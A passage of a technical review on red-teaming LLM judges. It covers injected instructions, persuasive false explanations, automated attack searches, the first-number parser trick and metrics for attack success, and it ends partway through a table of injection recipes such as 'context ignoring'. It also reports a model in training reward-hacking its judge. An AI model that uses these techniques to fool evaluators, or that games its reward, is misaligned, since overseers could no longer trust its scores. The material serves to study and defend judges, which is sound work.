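# Testing LLM judges against adversarial inputs: attacks, prompt isolation and calibrated confidence

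## What an LLM judge is and who attacks it

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to score, label or compare texts. The text being judged is called the candidate. Its author may be a student, a company or another model, and often has something to gain from the verdict. The practice took hold after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers with people's choices and found that they agreed in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other. People soon adopted LLM judges because human marking is slow and expensive, and simple programs cope badly with open-ended answers.

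Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of the field, write the judge as a function:

R = P_θ(X_n, C)

Here R is the verdict, which may be a score, a label, a ranking or a written rationale. X_n is the set of n candidates, C is the context (instructions, criteria and any worked examples), and θ is the model's weights. An attack can enter through the candidates, the context or the weights, and the entry point largely determines what a defender can do about it.

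### A grader, part by part

The simplest LLM judge is a direct judge, which gives its verdict in one call, without debate, tools or a second reviewer. For example, a history teacher might set one up to mark a quiz, using software that assembles a prompt from six parts.

| Part | In the example | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | You are marking a history quiz. | Teacher |
| Criteria | An answer is correct if it gives the same year as the reference. | Teacher |
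| Question | In which year did the Berlin Wall fall? | Teacher |
| Reference answer | 1989 | Teacher |
| Candidate | The Wall came down in 1987. | Student |
| Output format | Give a one-sentence reason, then a field "correct" that holds yes or no. | Teacher |

The software joins the parts into one text and sends it to the model. For this student the model might return a sentence noting that 1987 does not match 1989, followed by "no" in the field. A parser, a few lines of ordinary code, skips the reasoning, finds the "no" in the field and enters a zero in the mark book. An attack therefore helps the student only if it changes that one word.

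Working graders look much like this. The one in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions, ran on OpenAI's o3-mini and returned four fields: the final answer extracted from the response, the judge's reasoning, a yes or no, and the confidence stated in the response. Its prompt forbids the model to solve the problem or to argue for any answer except the reference. *MedBrowseComp* (2025), a benchmark of medical research tasks, reused most of that prompt without the confidence field, and *OpenResearcher* (2026) still used nearly the same wording in March 2026. An earlier grader, in *Judging the Judges* (2024), asks for the single word "correct" or "incorrect", with "maybe" for cases that a person should review. Judges sometimes break the required output format, so the parser finds no verdict. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 broke the format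 in 1 to 4% of comparisons, and GPT-4 never did.

Judge prompts differ in how much they specify. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined nine widely used ones. All nine tell the model to score or compare answers, but only five state the criteria, and only one has the model work out its own answer before it reads the ones it is judging.

### Scores, preferences and reference answers

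The teacher's binary grader takes one candidate at a time and returns one of two labels. Pointwise judging also takes one candidate at a time, but usually returns a number. Zheng and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 10. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) uses a scale of 1 to 5, with a sentence describing what earns each score and a reference answer that represents a 5. In pairwise judging, the model sees two candidates and picks the better one. Zheng and colleagues allowed ties, but the pairwise prompt in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) does not.

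In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of contestants, while pointwise scores can miss small differences and drift when the judge model changes. An attacker's task also depends on the form of judging. Raising a pointwise score by one point may not change any decision based on it, whereas an attack on a binary verdict has to flip it to have any effect. In a pairwise comparison, the candidate has to beat a rival that its author has never seen.

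A reference answer changes the judge's task more than the choice of scale does. With one, the model mostly has to check whether two texts mean the same thing. Without one, it has to know the answer or work it out, with the candidate answer already in its prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, each pair in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. That fell to 6 when it was told to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it was given a reference answer. In one case, about a bill for books, GPT-4 wrote out the sum of 100, 90 and 90 and gave the total as 295, the figure in one of the candidate answers. When it received the question alone, it got 280. The sample is tiny and the model is long out of date, but a wrong candidate answer led GPT-4 into an arithmetic error even though nobody was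 attacking it.

In an intermediate setup, the judge receives source documents instead of a reference answer. One prompt in *JEV-as-a-Judge* instructs the model to decide whether the supplied evidence supports an answer and to disregard everything else.

### Where judges work, and who gains from a wrong verdict

On a benchmark, a developer who fools the judge can get a score that their model did not earn. Entrants in an exam or a coding contest can gain in the same way. If a search engine uses a judge to label pages as relevant to a query, a page's owner can profit from an undeserved label. Makers of software tools have the same motive when AI agents choose among tools this way.

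In safety scoring, the judge decides whether an output is harmful, and people can gain from errors in either direction. A user seeking forbidden material gains when the judge lets it through, and a developer gains when a test undercounts the model's harmful outputs. A researcher publishing a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) gains when the test overcounts them.

Training differs from the other cases because nobody has to intend an attack on the judge. In reinforcement learning, a judge's verdict can serve as the reward, and training then reinforces whatever text earned it. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which the model being trained ended up writing little more than the opening words of a solution, because the judge kept rewarding them. Although this outcome hurts the developer, the model behaves much like a patient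 attacker, making a very large number of attempts and keeping what works.

### The content author as attacker

Security researchers call the student in the example a content author, someone who is authorised to submit a text and uses it to influence the verdict. According to Li and colleagues, this attacker can write anything in the candidate, including commands, but cannot change the judge's prompt or weights, tamper with the submission in transit or, in pairwise judging, see the competing answer. In the survey's notation, the attacker controls only one member of X_n. Digital signatures and encrypted connections don't prevent the attack, because the hostile text arrives inside a genuine submission from an authorised person.

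People do attack LLM judges. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) drew on a contest on the data-science site Kaggle, where entrants wrote short essays designed to make several LLM judges disagree about the score.

Attackers differ in what they know as well as in what they can change. Some write without information about the judge and use the same text on every item (a static attack). Others revise their text in response to the judge's scores, or tailor it to what they know of the defence (an adaptive attack). For a public benchmark, it is prudent to assume that the attacker has read the judge's prompt, since papers such as *Humanity's Last Exam* print theirs in full.

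Maloyan and Namiot contrast the content author with an attacker who can reach the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model. In their April 2025 tests on five models, including GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus, attacks through the system prompt succeeded 11.5 to 16.4 percentage points more often than the same attacks through the candidate text. This is unsurprising, because someone with full control of the template can rewrite the criteria and has little need for tricks. The remedy is ordinary access control, which limits who may edit the file and determines who checks the edits. Access control cannot shut out content authors, because the judge's purpose is to evaluate the text they submit.

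Attackers can also target a judge's rubric or its training data, and Al Masoud and colleagues found work on both. In 2026, Ding and colleagues edited only the wording of a judge's rubric. The judge still did well on the benchmark its operators would use to check it, but its accuracy on harmlessness comparisons outside that benchmark fell by up to 27.9%. In 2025, Tong and colleagues poisoned 1% of a judge's training data, which roughly tripled the score the attacker's model received.

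The survey's team screened 863 works, kept 45, and found eight that attack a judge directly, two during training and six after deployment. Most of the other papers use judges as tools for security tasks. Eight is surely an undercount of such research, because the team admitted a preprint only if at least one of its authors had more than 5,000 citations, and much of the work in this field first appears as preprints. The judges attacked in those eight papers are mostly models of the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 generation, which newer models have since replaced.

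### One stream of tokens

The table above has a column for who wrote each part of the prompt, but the model doesn't receive that information separately from the text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single continuous run of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), with tags that mark passages as coming from the system, the user or a tool. The model is supposed to give system text priority over user text, and to treat a tool's output as information rather than instructions. But the tags are themselves tokens in the same run, and nothing outside the model enforces these priorities.

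Conventional software keeps code and data apart by design. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but don't provide a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues, with a proof, that perfect prevention of injected instructions is mathematically impossible in present models, because they map instructions and data into the same vector space without an enforced separation between the two. Such a result rules out a failure rate of zero, but only testing can show whether the real rate is one in two or one in a million.

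Judges often give up the protection that tags could offer. *Humanity's Last Exam* describes its entire grading template as a system prompt, with the candidate's response pasted into the middle and further instructions after it. If the team sent it to the model in that form, the response was part of the most privileged message, and no tag separated it from the grading instructions. Some newer prompts add a warning, though the *OpenResearcher* prompt of March 2026 does not. The grader prompt in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (October 2026) labels the response "untrusted data" and marks its beginning and end, and *JEV-as-a-Judge* instructs its model to treat candidate text as data.

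A judge also has to read every candidate closely to assess it, even a suspicious one. Many other programs avoid this difficulty. An email filter, for example, can discard a suspicious message unread.

### Four kinds of attack, and ordinary bias

The student who wrote 1987 has, broadly, four ways to go after the mark without correcting the year.

| Attack | What the student adds | What has to go wrong |
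|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | A note to the grader about which mark to give | The model treats part of the candidate as a command |
| Persuasive false claim | A confident assurance that 1987 is the accepted date | The model takes an assertion for evidence |
| Imitation reasoning | The outward form of careful working, with no working in it | The model takes the look of reasoning for reasoning |
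| Plausible explanation | An orderly, detailed case for 1987 | The model follows the argument and misses the flaw |

An injected instruction works only if the model mistakes data for a command, but other attacks don't depend on that mistake. A judge that treats the whole candidate as data, as the newer prompts instruct it to, can still accept a false claim. Separating instructions from data, even if someone achieved it, would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. Research has covered these attacks unevenly. Al Masoud and colleagues sort attacks on deployed judges into injected prompts and surface changes such as stray symbols, alongside broader robustness tests, but have no category for a candidate that argues well for something untrue.

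A judge can also be biased when nobody is attacking it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists familiar biases towards whichever answer comes first or second, longer answers, text from the judge's own model family, and a confident tone even when the content is wrong. A bias is a tendency across ordinary candidates, while an attack is a text that somebody chose, or that training selected, because it gets a particular verdict. Some biases are no use to a content author. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts only 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 23.8%, but an author who does not control the order can benefit only by chance.

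Length is different because the author does control it. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and padded each list with reworded copies of its own items. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. They called this an attack although they were using it to measure a bias, so the two can be hard to tell apart. The direction of the bias also varies between judges. In April 2026, *Judging the Judges* (unrelated to the 2024 paper with the same main title) found that three of its five judges favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned slightly towards shorter ones. Whether padding helps or hurts an author would thus depend on the judge, and an author who can submit drafts will soon find out which it does.

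Remedies for bias do not necessarily work against hostile text either. The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders. In the same 2026 tests, this lowered the accuracy of three of the judges by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on a benchmark that the paper treats as adversarial.

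## Designing the test: items, controls, search and metrics

A tester needs to know the right verdict before calling the grader's verdict wrong. The quiz answer of 1987 makes a good test item because a "yes" from the grader is an error whatever the student adds. Essays and summaries are harder to use because a mark of 7 may be generous or fair. Without existing marks for the essays, a tester can't tell a successful attack from an ordinary difference of opinion.

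### Items with a known verdict

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by working with pairs of answers. Their test framework, RobustJudge, takes tasks from public datasets that have reference answers: 600 translations, 300 news summaries, 900 programming tasks and 288 questions in logic, mathematics and professional subjects. For each task, a small open model, OpenChat-3.5, wrote a deliberately poor answer, and people checked that it had the intended faults. The poor answer should score low on its own and lose to the reference, so nobody has to decide exactly what score it deserves.

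The wide gap in quality between the two answers makes the right verdict clear, but it also makes the attack harder than it often is, since an attacker with a middling answer has a much smaller gap to overcome. OpenChat-3.5 was also one of the judges under test. Some judges favour text from their own model family, so its verdicts may have been biased towards the poor answers before any attack.

For questions with a single right answer, testers can use real mistakes by a model. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, which studies judges that look at an image as well as text. They had GPT-5.4 mini answer 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, and it got 96 wrong. They built a benchmark, JUPE, from these answers. It keeps the image, question and answer fixed and changes only the accompanying explanation,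 so any consistent change in the verdicts must come from the explanation.

Genuine mistakes tend to fall on hard questions, though, where a judge may accept a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. Cai and colleagues therefore added 70 easy questions and instructed GPT-5.4 mini to write wrong answers to them. When the judges answered these questions themselves, they got about 93% right on average, so not knowing the answer can explain few of their judging errors.

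Even the verdicts treated as known need checking. Four people reviewed a sample of 60 JUPE items, and a majority agreed with the dataset's answer on about 93% of the items they considered sound. If the remaining answers are wrong, a perfect judge could appear to err on as many as one item in fifteen. This affects absolute error rates more than comparisons between judging with and without an explanation, because the same mislabelled items appear in both conditions.

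In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) largely avoid the labelling problem by replacing the answer with the attack text. The candidate contains no solution, so it should fail whatever the question was. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, since a student would more likely add the attack to an honest attempt.

### Controls without an attack

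A judge that fails every candidate would get a perfect robustness score on a test made up only of attacks. So testers also need benign controls, which are ordinary candidates that show whether a defence has changed the judge's normal marking.

Gros and Gleave tested a defence that presents the candidate to the judge as the result of a tool call. Tool results rank lowest in the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority among messages that models are trained to follow, so the judge should trust them least. They ran each version of the prompt on ordinary candidates for three tasks. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong verdict, the controls were correct reference answers and altered, incorrect ones. For MT-Bench, where the judge scores answers from 1 to 10, they used real answers from GPT-5.4-nano. For Arena-Hard, a pairwise benchmark, they compared answers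 from o3-mini with answers from the weaker GPT-4.1-nano.

Gros and Gleave used an equivalence test to analyse these controls. They fixed a margin in advance, 5 percentage points for the binary and pairwise tasks and half a point for the ten-point scale, and treated a prompt as equivalent to the standard one only if the whole 90% interval for the difference fell within that margin. An ordinary significance test would be unsuitable because it can fail to find a difference when the sample is small, and the tester would then declare a harmful defence harmless.

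Most combinations passed. The clearest failure was Qwen3-8b on Arena-Hard, where the weaker of two honest answers won about 16% of the time under the standard prompt and 33 to 39% when the answers arrived as tool results. A tester who saw only that model's attack results would have blamed the attacks for errors that came from the new prompt layout.

The attack also needs a control, because adding any text to a candidate makes it longer and changes its appearance, and the judge may react to that alone. JUPE includes empty explanations, which describe careful examination without mentioning anything in the image, and mismatched ones, which come from a different question in the same field. Human raters gave these controls 1.9 out of 5 for coherence as reasoning for the answer, compared with 4.5 for a sample of the plausible explanations. If the plausible explanations change verdicts and the empty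 ones do not, the presence of an explanation alone can't be the cause.

Some papers merge robustness and ordinary performance into one figure, which can mislead. For a filter, Li and colleagues define benign utility as the share of honest inputs that it lets through. For a defence that changes the prompt, they define it as how well the defence preserves the judge's ordinary scores. They then rank defences by the average of the remaining attack success rate and the share of utility lost, with lower scores ranking higher. On translation, the best of their eight defences scored 30.3%. Using no defence would have scored about 29.9% and ranked first, because attacks on the undefended judges succeeded about 59.7% of the time and a judge without a defence loses no utility. An operator who worries more about attacks than about false alarms would give attack success more weight than lost utility,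 which is possible only if the paper reports them separately.

### From scores to success rates

When a judge gives scores, somebody has to decide how large a change counts as a successful attack. Li and colleagues begin with the change in score and subtract any real change in the text, because an attack that rewrites an answer may happen to improve it. Let s be the judge's score before the attack and s′ the score after it, on a scale of 1 to 10. Let q and q′ be the quality of the text before and after, on a scale of 0 to 1, according to a separate program. For translations and summaries, that program is BLEURT, a trained model that compares a text with the reference. For one item, the quality-corrected score shift, or iSDR (short for improved score difference rate), is:

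iSDR = 0.1 × (s′ − s) − (q′ − q)

Suppose a score rises from 3 to 7 while measured quality rises from 0.40 to 0.45. The score has gone up by 0.40 of the scale, the better text accounts for 0.05 of that, and iSDR is 0.35. Li and colleagues report the average iSDR over all items, and they define the pointwise attack success rate as the share of items where it is positive:

ASR = (number of items with iSDR > 0) / (number of items)

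Under this definition, a rise from 3 to 4 counts as much as a rise from 3 to 10. Averaged over seven attacks, GPT-5 had an ASR of 82.8% but a mean iSDR of 0.118, a little over one point out of ten. JudgeLM-13B, an open model trained for judging, had a lower ASR of 62.3% and a higher mean iSDR of 0.170. The attacks therefore succeeded more often against GPT-5 but raised its scores less on average. Which figure matters depends on the decision being made. A single point can settle a close ranking, but it rarely lifts a very bad essay over a pass mark.

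An attack can count as a success without raising the score. If it lowers measured quality from 0.40 to 0.35 and the score stays at 3, iSDR is 0.05, and the item counts as a success. There is a case for this, because a sound judge should give a worse text a lower score. But these judges give whole-number scores, and a loss of 0.05 corresponds to half a point, so even a perfect judge might be unable to reflect it. Stray text in the middle of a translation will usually make it less like the reference, so an attack could count as successful even if the judge completely ignored the injected instruction.

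The programs that measure quality also add noise. For code, RobustJudge uses CodeBLEU, which compares a program's wording and structure with those of a reference program. Human auditors examined 113 pairs in which the attack had left the main code alone and its quality had not changed. The CodeBLEU score stayed the same in 77% of them and rose or fell in the rest. With a threshold of exactly zero, a small change in the score can turn a failure into a success or the reverse. A tester can estimate how often this happens by adding harmless filler to the candidates and counting how many "succeed". Reporting how many scores rose by at least one, three or five points also helps.

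For pairwise judging, Li and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and count every choice that isn't the reference:

P-ASR = (failures to choose the reference, over both orders) / (2 × number of items)

This formula doesn't account for what the judge would have done without the attack. If a judge picks the poor translation in 15% of ordinary comparisons, an attack with no effect will still get a P-ASR of about 15%. A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first will score 50%. The remedy is to run the same pairs without the attack and report both figures.

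The flip rate is the share of the judge's initially correct verdicts that the attack overturns. Cai and colleagues object that it hides how much damage the attack did. A judge that rejects 80 wrong answers and then accepts 40 of them under attack has a flip rate of 50%, and so does a judge that rejects 4 and then accepts 2. If the judge rejected none to begin with, the flip rate is undefined.

The win rate expected by chance also changes with the number of candidates. Li and colleagues had OpenChat-3.5 choose the best of up to ten answers, one of which contained an attack. That answer's win rate fell most sharply when the number of candidates rose from two to three. They suggest that extra rivals make it harder for the attacked answer to come first, but random choice would produce the same pattern, since its success rate drops from 50% to 33% at that step and by smaller amounts afterwards.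 It would be fairer to compare each result with the chance rate, which is one divided by the number of candidates.

### When two success rates can be compared

Gros and Gleave define success differently for each task. On GSM8K the judge has to return "correct", on MT-Bench it has to give a score of at least 5, and on Arena-Hard the attack text has to win outright against an answer from o3-mini. An ASR of 40% on MT-Bench therefore doesn't show whether the judge is safer than one with an ASR of 80% in RobustJudge, because RobustJudge would count a rise in score from 3 to 4 as a success and the MT-Bench test would not.

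*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when such comparisons are sound. Its main example is jailbreaking, but the same reasoning applies to attacks on judges. Each ASR estimates an underlying probability that depends on what counts as success, which tasks the attacker cares about, and what the attacker knows and can do. Two ASRs are comparable only if their underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its probability accurately. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another would fail the first requirement however many patients it enrolled.

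The number of attempts is easy to overlook. If an attack works 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts against the same judge and needs only one success will succeed about 65% of the time. Single-attempt results therefore can't be compared directly with best-of-ten results, even if both papers call the figure ASR.

Chouldechova and colleagues also separate the true standard of success from the judge that applies it. Tests of attacks on judges mostly avoid confusing the two because the correct verdicts are known. The problem is often serious in jailbreak testing, where a fallible LLM judge decides whether the jailbreak worked. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends that papers check the judge against a sample labelled by people and correct the ASR for the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are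 real. In simple form, a reported ASR of 60% and a precision of 70% give a corrected ASR of 42%. When *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) applied a correction of this kind, the success rates of several jailbreak methods fell significantly.

False alarms add up when the attacker gets many attempts and the tester counts any flagged output as a success. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs will flag at least one of 50 harmless outputs about 64% of the time, if its errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that evaluations became more reliable when testers collected several flagged outputs for each task instead of stopping at the first.

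### Rejection rates, d' and c

Binary verdicts allow clearer measures, provided that the test includes right answers as well as wrong ones. Cai and colleagues use two rates:

Correct rejection rate (CRR) = wrong candidates rejected / all wrong candidates

Incorrect rejection rate (IRR) = right candidates rejected / all right candidates

If every candidate is wrong and carries an attack, ASR is 1 − CRR. The incorrect rejection rate measures how often the judge rejects correct answers, which an attack-only test leaves out.

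An attack can raise acceptance of wrong answers in two ways. It can make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, or it can make the judge readier to accept everything. Signal detection theory, a set of methods long used in psychology, separates these with two quantities:

d' = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ × [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discriminability, d', is high when the judge rejects many wrong answers and few right ones. The decision criterion, c, measures how strict the judge is, and a lower value means it accepts answers more readily.

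A hypothetical judge grades 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, first unaltered and then with a persuasive note attached to each.

| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 80 | 60 |
| Right answers rejected | 20 | 8 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| d' | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| c | 0 | −0.58 |

The judge now accepts twice as many wrong answers, 40 instead of 20, but accuracy falls by only four points, which could be mistaken for noise. The drop is small because the judge also accepts 12 more right answers, which offsets most of the extra errors. Cai and colleagues saw the same pattern in real judges. Across 14 models, plausible explanations lowered average accuracy by less than 2 percentage points but lowered the correct rejection rate by 12.5 to 13.8 points.

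The last two rows of the table indicate that the judge's threshold for accepting an answer has dropped, while its discriminability (d') has hardly changed. The judge can still tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, so in principle a stricter threshold would undo much of the damage. If d' had collapsed instead, no threshold would help, because the judge could no longer tell the answers apart.

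Accuracy also depends on the share of submitted answers that are correct. If 90% are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but the failure is visible in its two rejection rates, which are both zero. Precision can also mislead. A judge that rejects only two answers, both wrong, has perfect precision over its rejections but may have missed nearly every error.

The two formulas assume that the evidence for right and wrong answers follows two normal curves of equal spread, which may not be true of a language model. They also break down at 0% and 100%, where z is infinite, so testers have to adjust those rates slightly before using them. Finally, they only work if the test includes right answers as well as wrong ones. RobustJudge attacks only poor answers, so we can't tell from its results whether a successful attack made the judge worse at telling right answers from wrong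 ones or just more lenient towards all answers.

### Fixed templates and automated search

Testers can take the attack text from a list or search for it. Li and colleagues did both. Eight of their attacks are fixed recipes, such as inserting a standard passage into the answer, and need no information from the judge. Seven are searches, some of which revise the text in response to the judge's scores, while others use the internals of an open model to find text that may also work on a closed one.

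Fixed templates take little effort to run and repeat, and they give every judge the same text. They suit a quick check after a change of model or prompt. They are a weak test of a defence, because its designer may have seen the same templates and blocked them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and injected instructions, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of these defences.

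The evidence for search is less one-sided when the target is a judge. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) reported that an adaptive search beat every other attack on four of the five judges it tested, with success rates of up to 73.8%. On the fifth, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another attack did slightly better (60.1% against 58.2%). In Li and colleagues' translation tests, a combination of fixed templates outperformed all seven searches, but those searches ran for a limited number of steps, and some tuned the text on one model and used it on another. Readers can't tell much about the strength of an "optimised" attack unless the paper also gives the attacker's budget and access.

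An attack can be both static and adaptive, because "static" describes how the finished text is used and "adaptive" describes how the attacker arrived at it. Gros and Gleave's attackers revise their text after seeing the judge's replies, so the search is adaptive. The resulting text is static because the same words have to work on every question.

| Test | Is the text written for each item? | Does the attacker see the judge's replies or scores? |
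|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fixed templates | No | No |
| Li and colleagues, searches using judge feedback | Yes | Yes |
| Gros and Gleave | No | Yes, during the search |
| Cai and colleagues | Yes | No |

### One search, step by step

In Gros and Gleave's design, an attacker model first writes a piece of text. The software puts it in the candidate's place in 20 test items and runs the judge on each. It then sends the attacker the share of items on which the attack succeeded and a few of the judge's replies, and the attacker writes a new version. After seven turns, the software tests the most successful text on 60 items not used in the search, and the reported ASR includes only those results.

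Gros and Gleave ran this with three attacker models (Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro), none of which was among the seven judges. For each combination of judge, task and prompt, each attacker ran six independent searches with different random seeds. These 18 searches used 2,520 judge verdicts, and testing used another 1,080. With seven judges, three tasks and five versions of the prompt, the whole experiment needs about 378,000 verdicts, which helps to explain why many papers use only a list of templates.

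Each version of the prompt gets its own attack searches, all with the same budget. If a text optimised against the plain prompt succeeds less often against the defended one, the defence may work, or the text may just be a poor fit for the new prompt. A side experiment by Gros and Gleave has this ambiguity. They took attacks found against GPT-5.4-mini in its default setting and replayed them with the model's reasoning raised to medium. On GSM8K with the plain prompt, success fell from 71% to 25%. They ran no new search against the medium-reasoning setting, so we don't know how much of that drop would remain after one.

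An equal budget doesn't guarantee that each prompt layout faces equally strong attacks, because an attacker model may be better at attacking one layout than another. Using three different attackers reduces that risk without removing it.

Keeping the 60 test items separate from the 20 search items guards against luck. Suppose seven attack texts each have a true success rate of 30%. Their measured rates on 20 items will vary, and if they vary independently, the best of the seven will average about 44%. Reporting that figure would overstate the success rate by almost half. The new items also show whether a text exploited some peculiarity of the search items.

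### Averages, persistent attackers and intervals

With the same judge and budget, one search may find a text that passes on nearly every item and the next may find nothing. When GPT-5.4 graded GSM8K with its instructions in the system message, the mean success rate over the 18 searches was 43%, but the upper quartile (the level that the best quarter of searches reached or exceeded) was 90%. The mean is the expected result for an attacker who runs one search. Attackers can often run several and keep the best, so the upper quartile is a better guide to the risk an operator faces. Gros and Gleave also considered reporting the single best search, but decided against it because one lucky run could determine the result.

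The choice of summary statistic can affect the conclusion. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MT-Bench, presenting the candidate as a tool result instead of putting everything in one user message made no clear difference to the mean but lowered the upper quartile by 6.7 percentage points.

Gros and Gleave used the bootstrap to show how much such figures might change if somebody repeated the study. The bootstrap imitates repetition by drawing new samples from the existing data. Each of 10,000 rounds draws 18 searches at random, six from each attacker model, with repeats allowed, and then draws 60 test items in the same way. Each round recalculates the difference between two prompts, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Both prompts use the same drawn items, so the effect of an unusually easy set mostly cancels out.

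Resampling only the items would give intervals that are much too narrow, because most of the uncertainty lies in whether a search finds a good attack. With both sources of uncertainty included, the intervals are wide. For GPT-5.4 on GSM8K, a difference of 31.6 percentage points between two prompts had an interval from 13.1 to 49.9. The intervals also treat the three attacker models as fixed, so they don't cover what a fourth might find. The study reports 60 differences, and about three would look significant by chance even if no prompt had any effect, so a pattern across many models is stronger evidence than any single difference.

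### Parser errors

A badly written parser can create or conceal successful attacks. The standard MT-Bench parser looks for the first number in square brackets. If the attack text contains a top score in that format and the judge quotes it while explaining the candidate's flaws, the parser records the top score, even though the judge gives a score of 1 a few lines later.

Gros and Gleave repeated the MT-Bench experiment with a parser that reads the last bracketed number, and told the attackers about the change. With the plain prompt, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 81% under the first-number parser and 1% under the last-number parser. The rate fell from 67% to 1% for Qwen3.5-flash and from 16% to 0% for GPT-5.4. Against Qwen3-8b, the weakest judge, attacks still succeeded 33% of the time, down from 51%. The figures come from fresh searches, not from re-parsing the same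 replies, so differences between the attacks may explain part of each drop. Still, a fall from 81% to 1% suggests that the parser caused most of the apparent weakness.

If a live system reads the first number, the attack does earn the high mark there, and 81% is the relevant figure. The lower figure describes the model's final verdicts and becomes relevant once the parser is fixed.

Parsers can also make a judge look safer than it is. Claude Haiku 4.5 often put the word "rating" inside the brackets with the number, which the MT-Bench parser couldn't read. On ordinary candidates, the share of readable replies ranged from 32% to 72%, depending on the prompt. Gros and Gleave counted unreadable replies as failed attacks, so a prompt that led Haiku to break the format more often would have appeared more robust. They therefore left Haiku out of their MT-Bench comparisons. When they applied a more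 tolerant parser to the ordinary candidates, it recovered at least 96% of the ratings, and the scores were similar under every prompt. Publishing the share of readable replies next to each ASR would let readers spot the problem.

### What these tests leave unmeasured

A static text has to work on every question, so it can't refer to any particular one. The history student knows that the question concerns the Berlin Wall, so he can invent a treaty, a newspaper report or a quarrel between historians to support the answer 1987. Gros and Gleave did not test texts tailored to the question, or additions that make a weak but genuine answer look better than it is, and they warn that defences might rank differently against these attacks. JUPE has a separate explanation for each question, but its writer got no feedback on whether the judge had believed the previous one.

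Static attacks are also limited in pairwise judging if the attacker doesn't know whether its text will appear first or second, because a text that argues for one position can win at most about half the time. Gros and Gleave reran part of the Arena-Hard test with the attacked answer always in second place, told the attackers so, and saw signs of slightly higher success rates. A low pairwise ASR may therefore be partly due to the attacker not knowing the order. An operator can keep the order unknown by shuffling the answers.

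RobustJudge does not test attackers who have read the system prompt or the filter's rules and write their attacks to get past them. Li and colleagues call this a stronger threat and leave it for future work. They also did not test attackers who converse with the judge and adjust each message to its last reply.

For these reasons, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* treats 1 − ASR as an estimate of robustness only for the attacks and search procedure used. A high ASR proves that a weakness exists, but a low one may reflect either a strong judge or a weak search, and seven turns with 20 items is a modest search. Gros and Gleave therefore draw conclusions about which prompts are easier to attack than others, and make no claim about the worst a skilled attacker could do.

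## Injected instructions

The student who answered 1987 can add an instruction to mark the answer correct. The prompt then contains two conflicting instructions for the same field: the teacher's criteria require "no", because 1987 is not 1989, and the student's instruction requires "yes". A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and the probability it assigns to each possible next token depends on all the text so far. The injection succeeds if it makes "yes" more likely than "no" at the point in the reply that the parser reads.

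Li and colleagues define the attacker's goal in much the same way. The attacker looks for a text r_m that maximises

P(top score | E(q, m, r_m))

where E is the complete judge prompt, built from the task q, the scoring rules m and the attacker's text. In pairwise judging, the prompt also contains a rival answer, and the attacker maximises the probability that the judge picks r_m.

Any text that raises this probability can work, but a command is the obvious choice because developers train these models to follow instructions in a prompt. The instruction hierarchy should stop the model from obeying the student if the model recognises that the line is part of the student's answer, a fact that many injections try to disguise.

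### Hand-written and optimised injections

People wrote the first injections by hand. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) traces the technique's rise to March 2023, when the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot produce false information. Job applicants soon hid similar lines in their résumés to influence automated screening.

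RobustJudge, the test framework built by Li and colleagues, includes six hand-written recipes of this kind.

| Recipe | What the attacker adds to the poor answer |
|---|---|
| Naive | A command and nothing else |
| Escape characters | Line breaks or similar characters before the command, so that it looks like a separate part of the prompt |
| Context ignoring | A request to disregard the earlier instructions |
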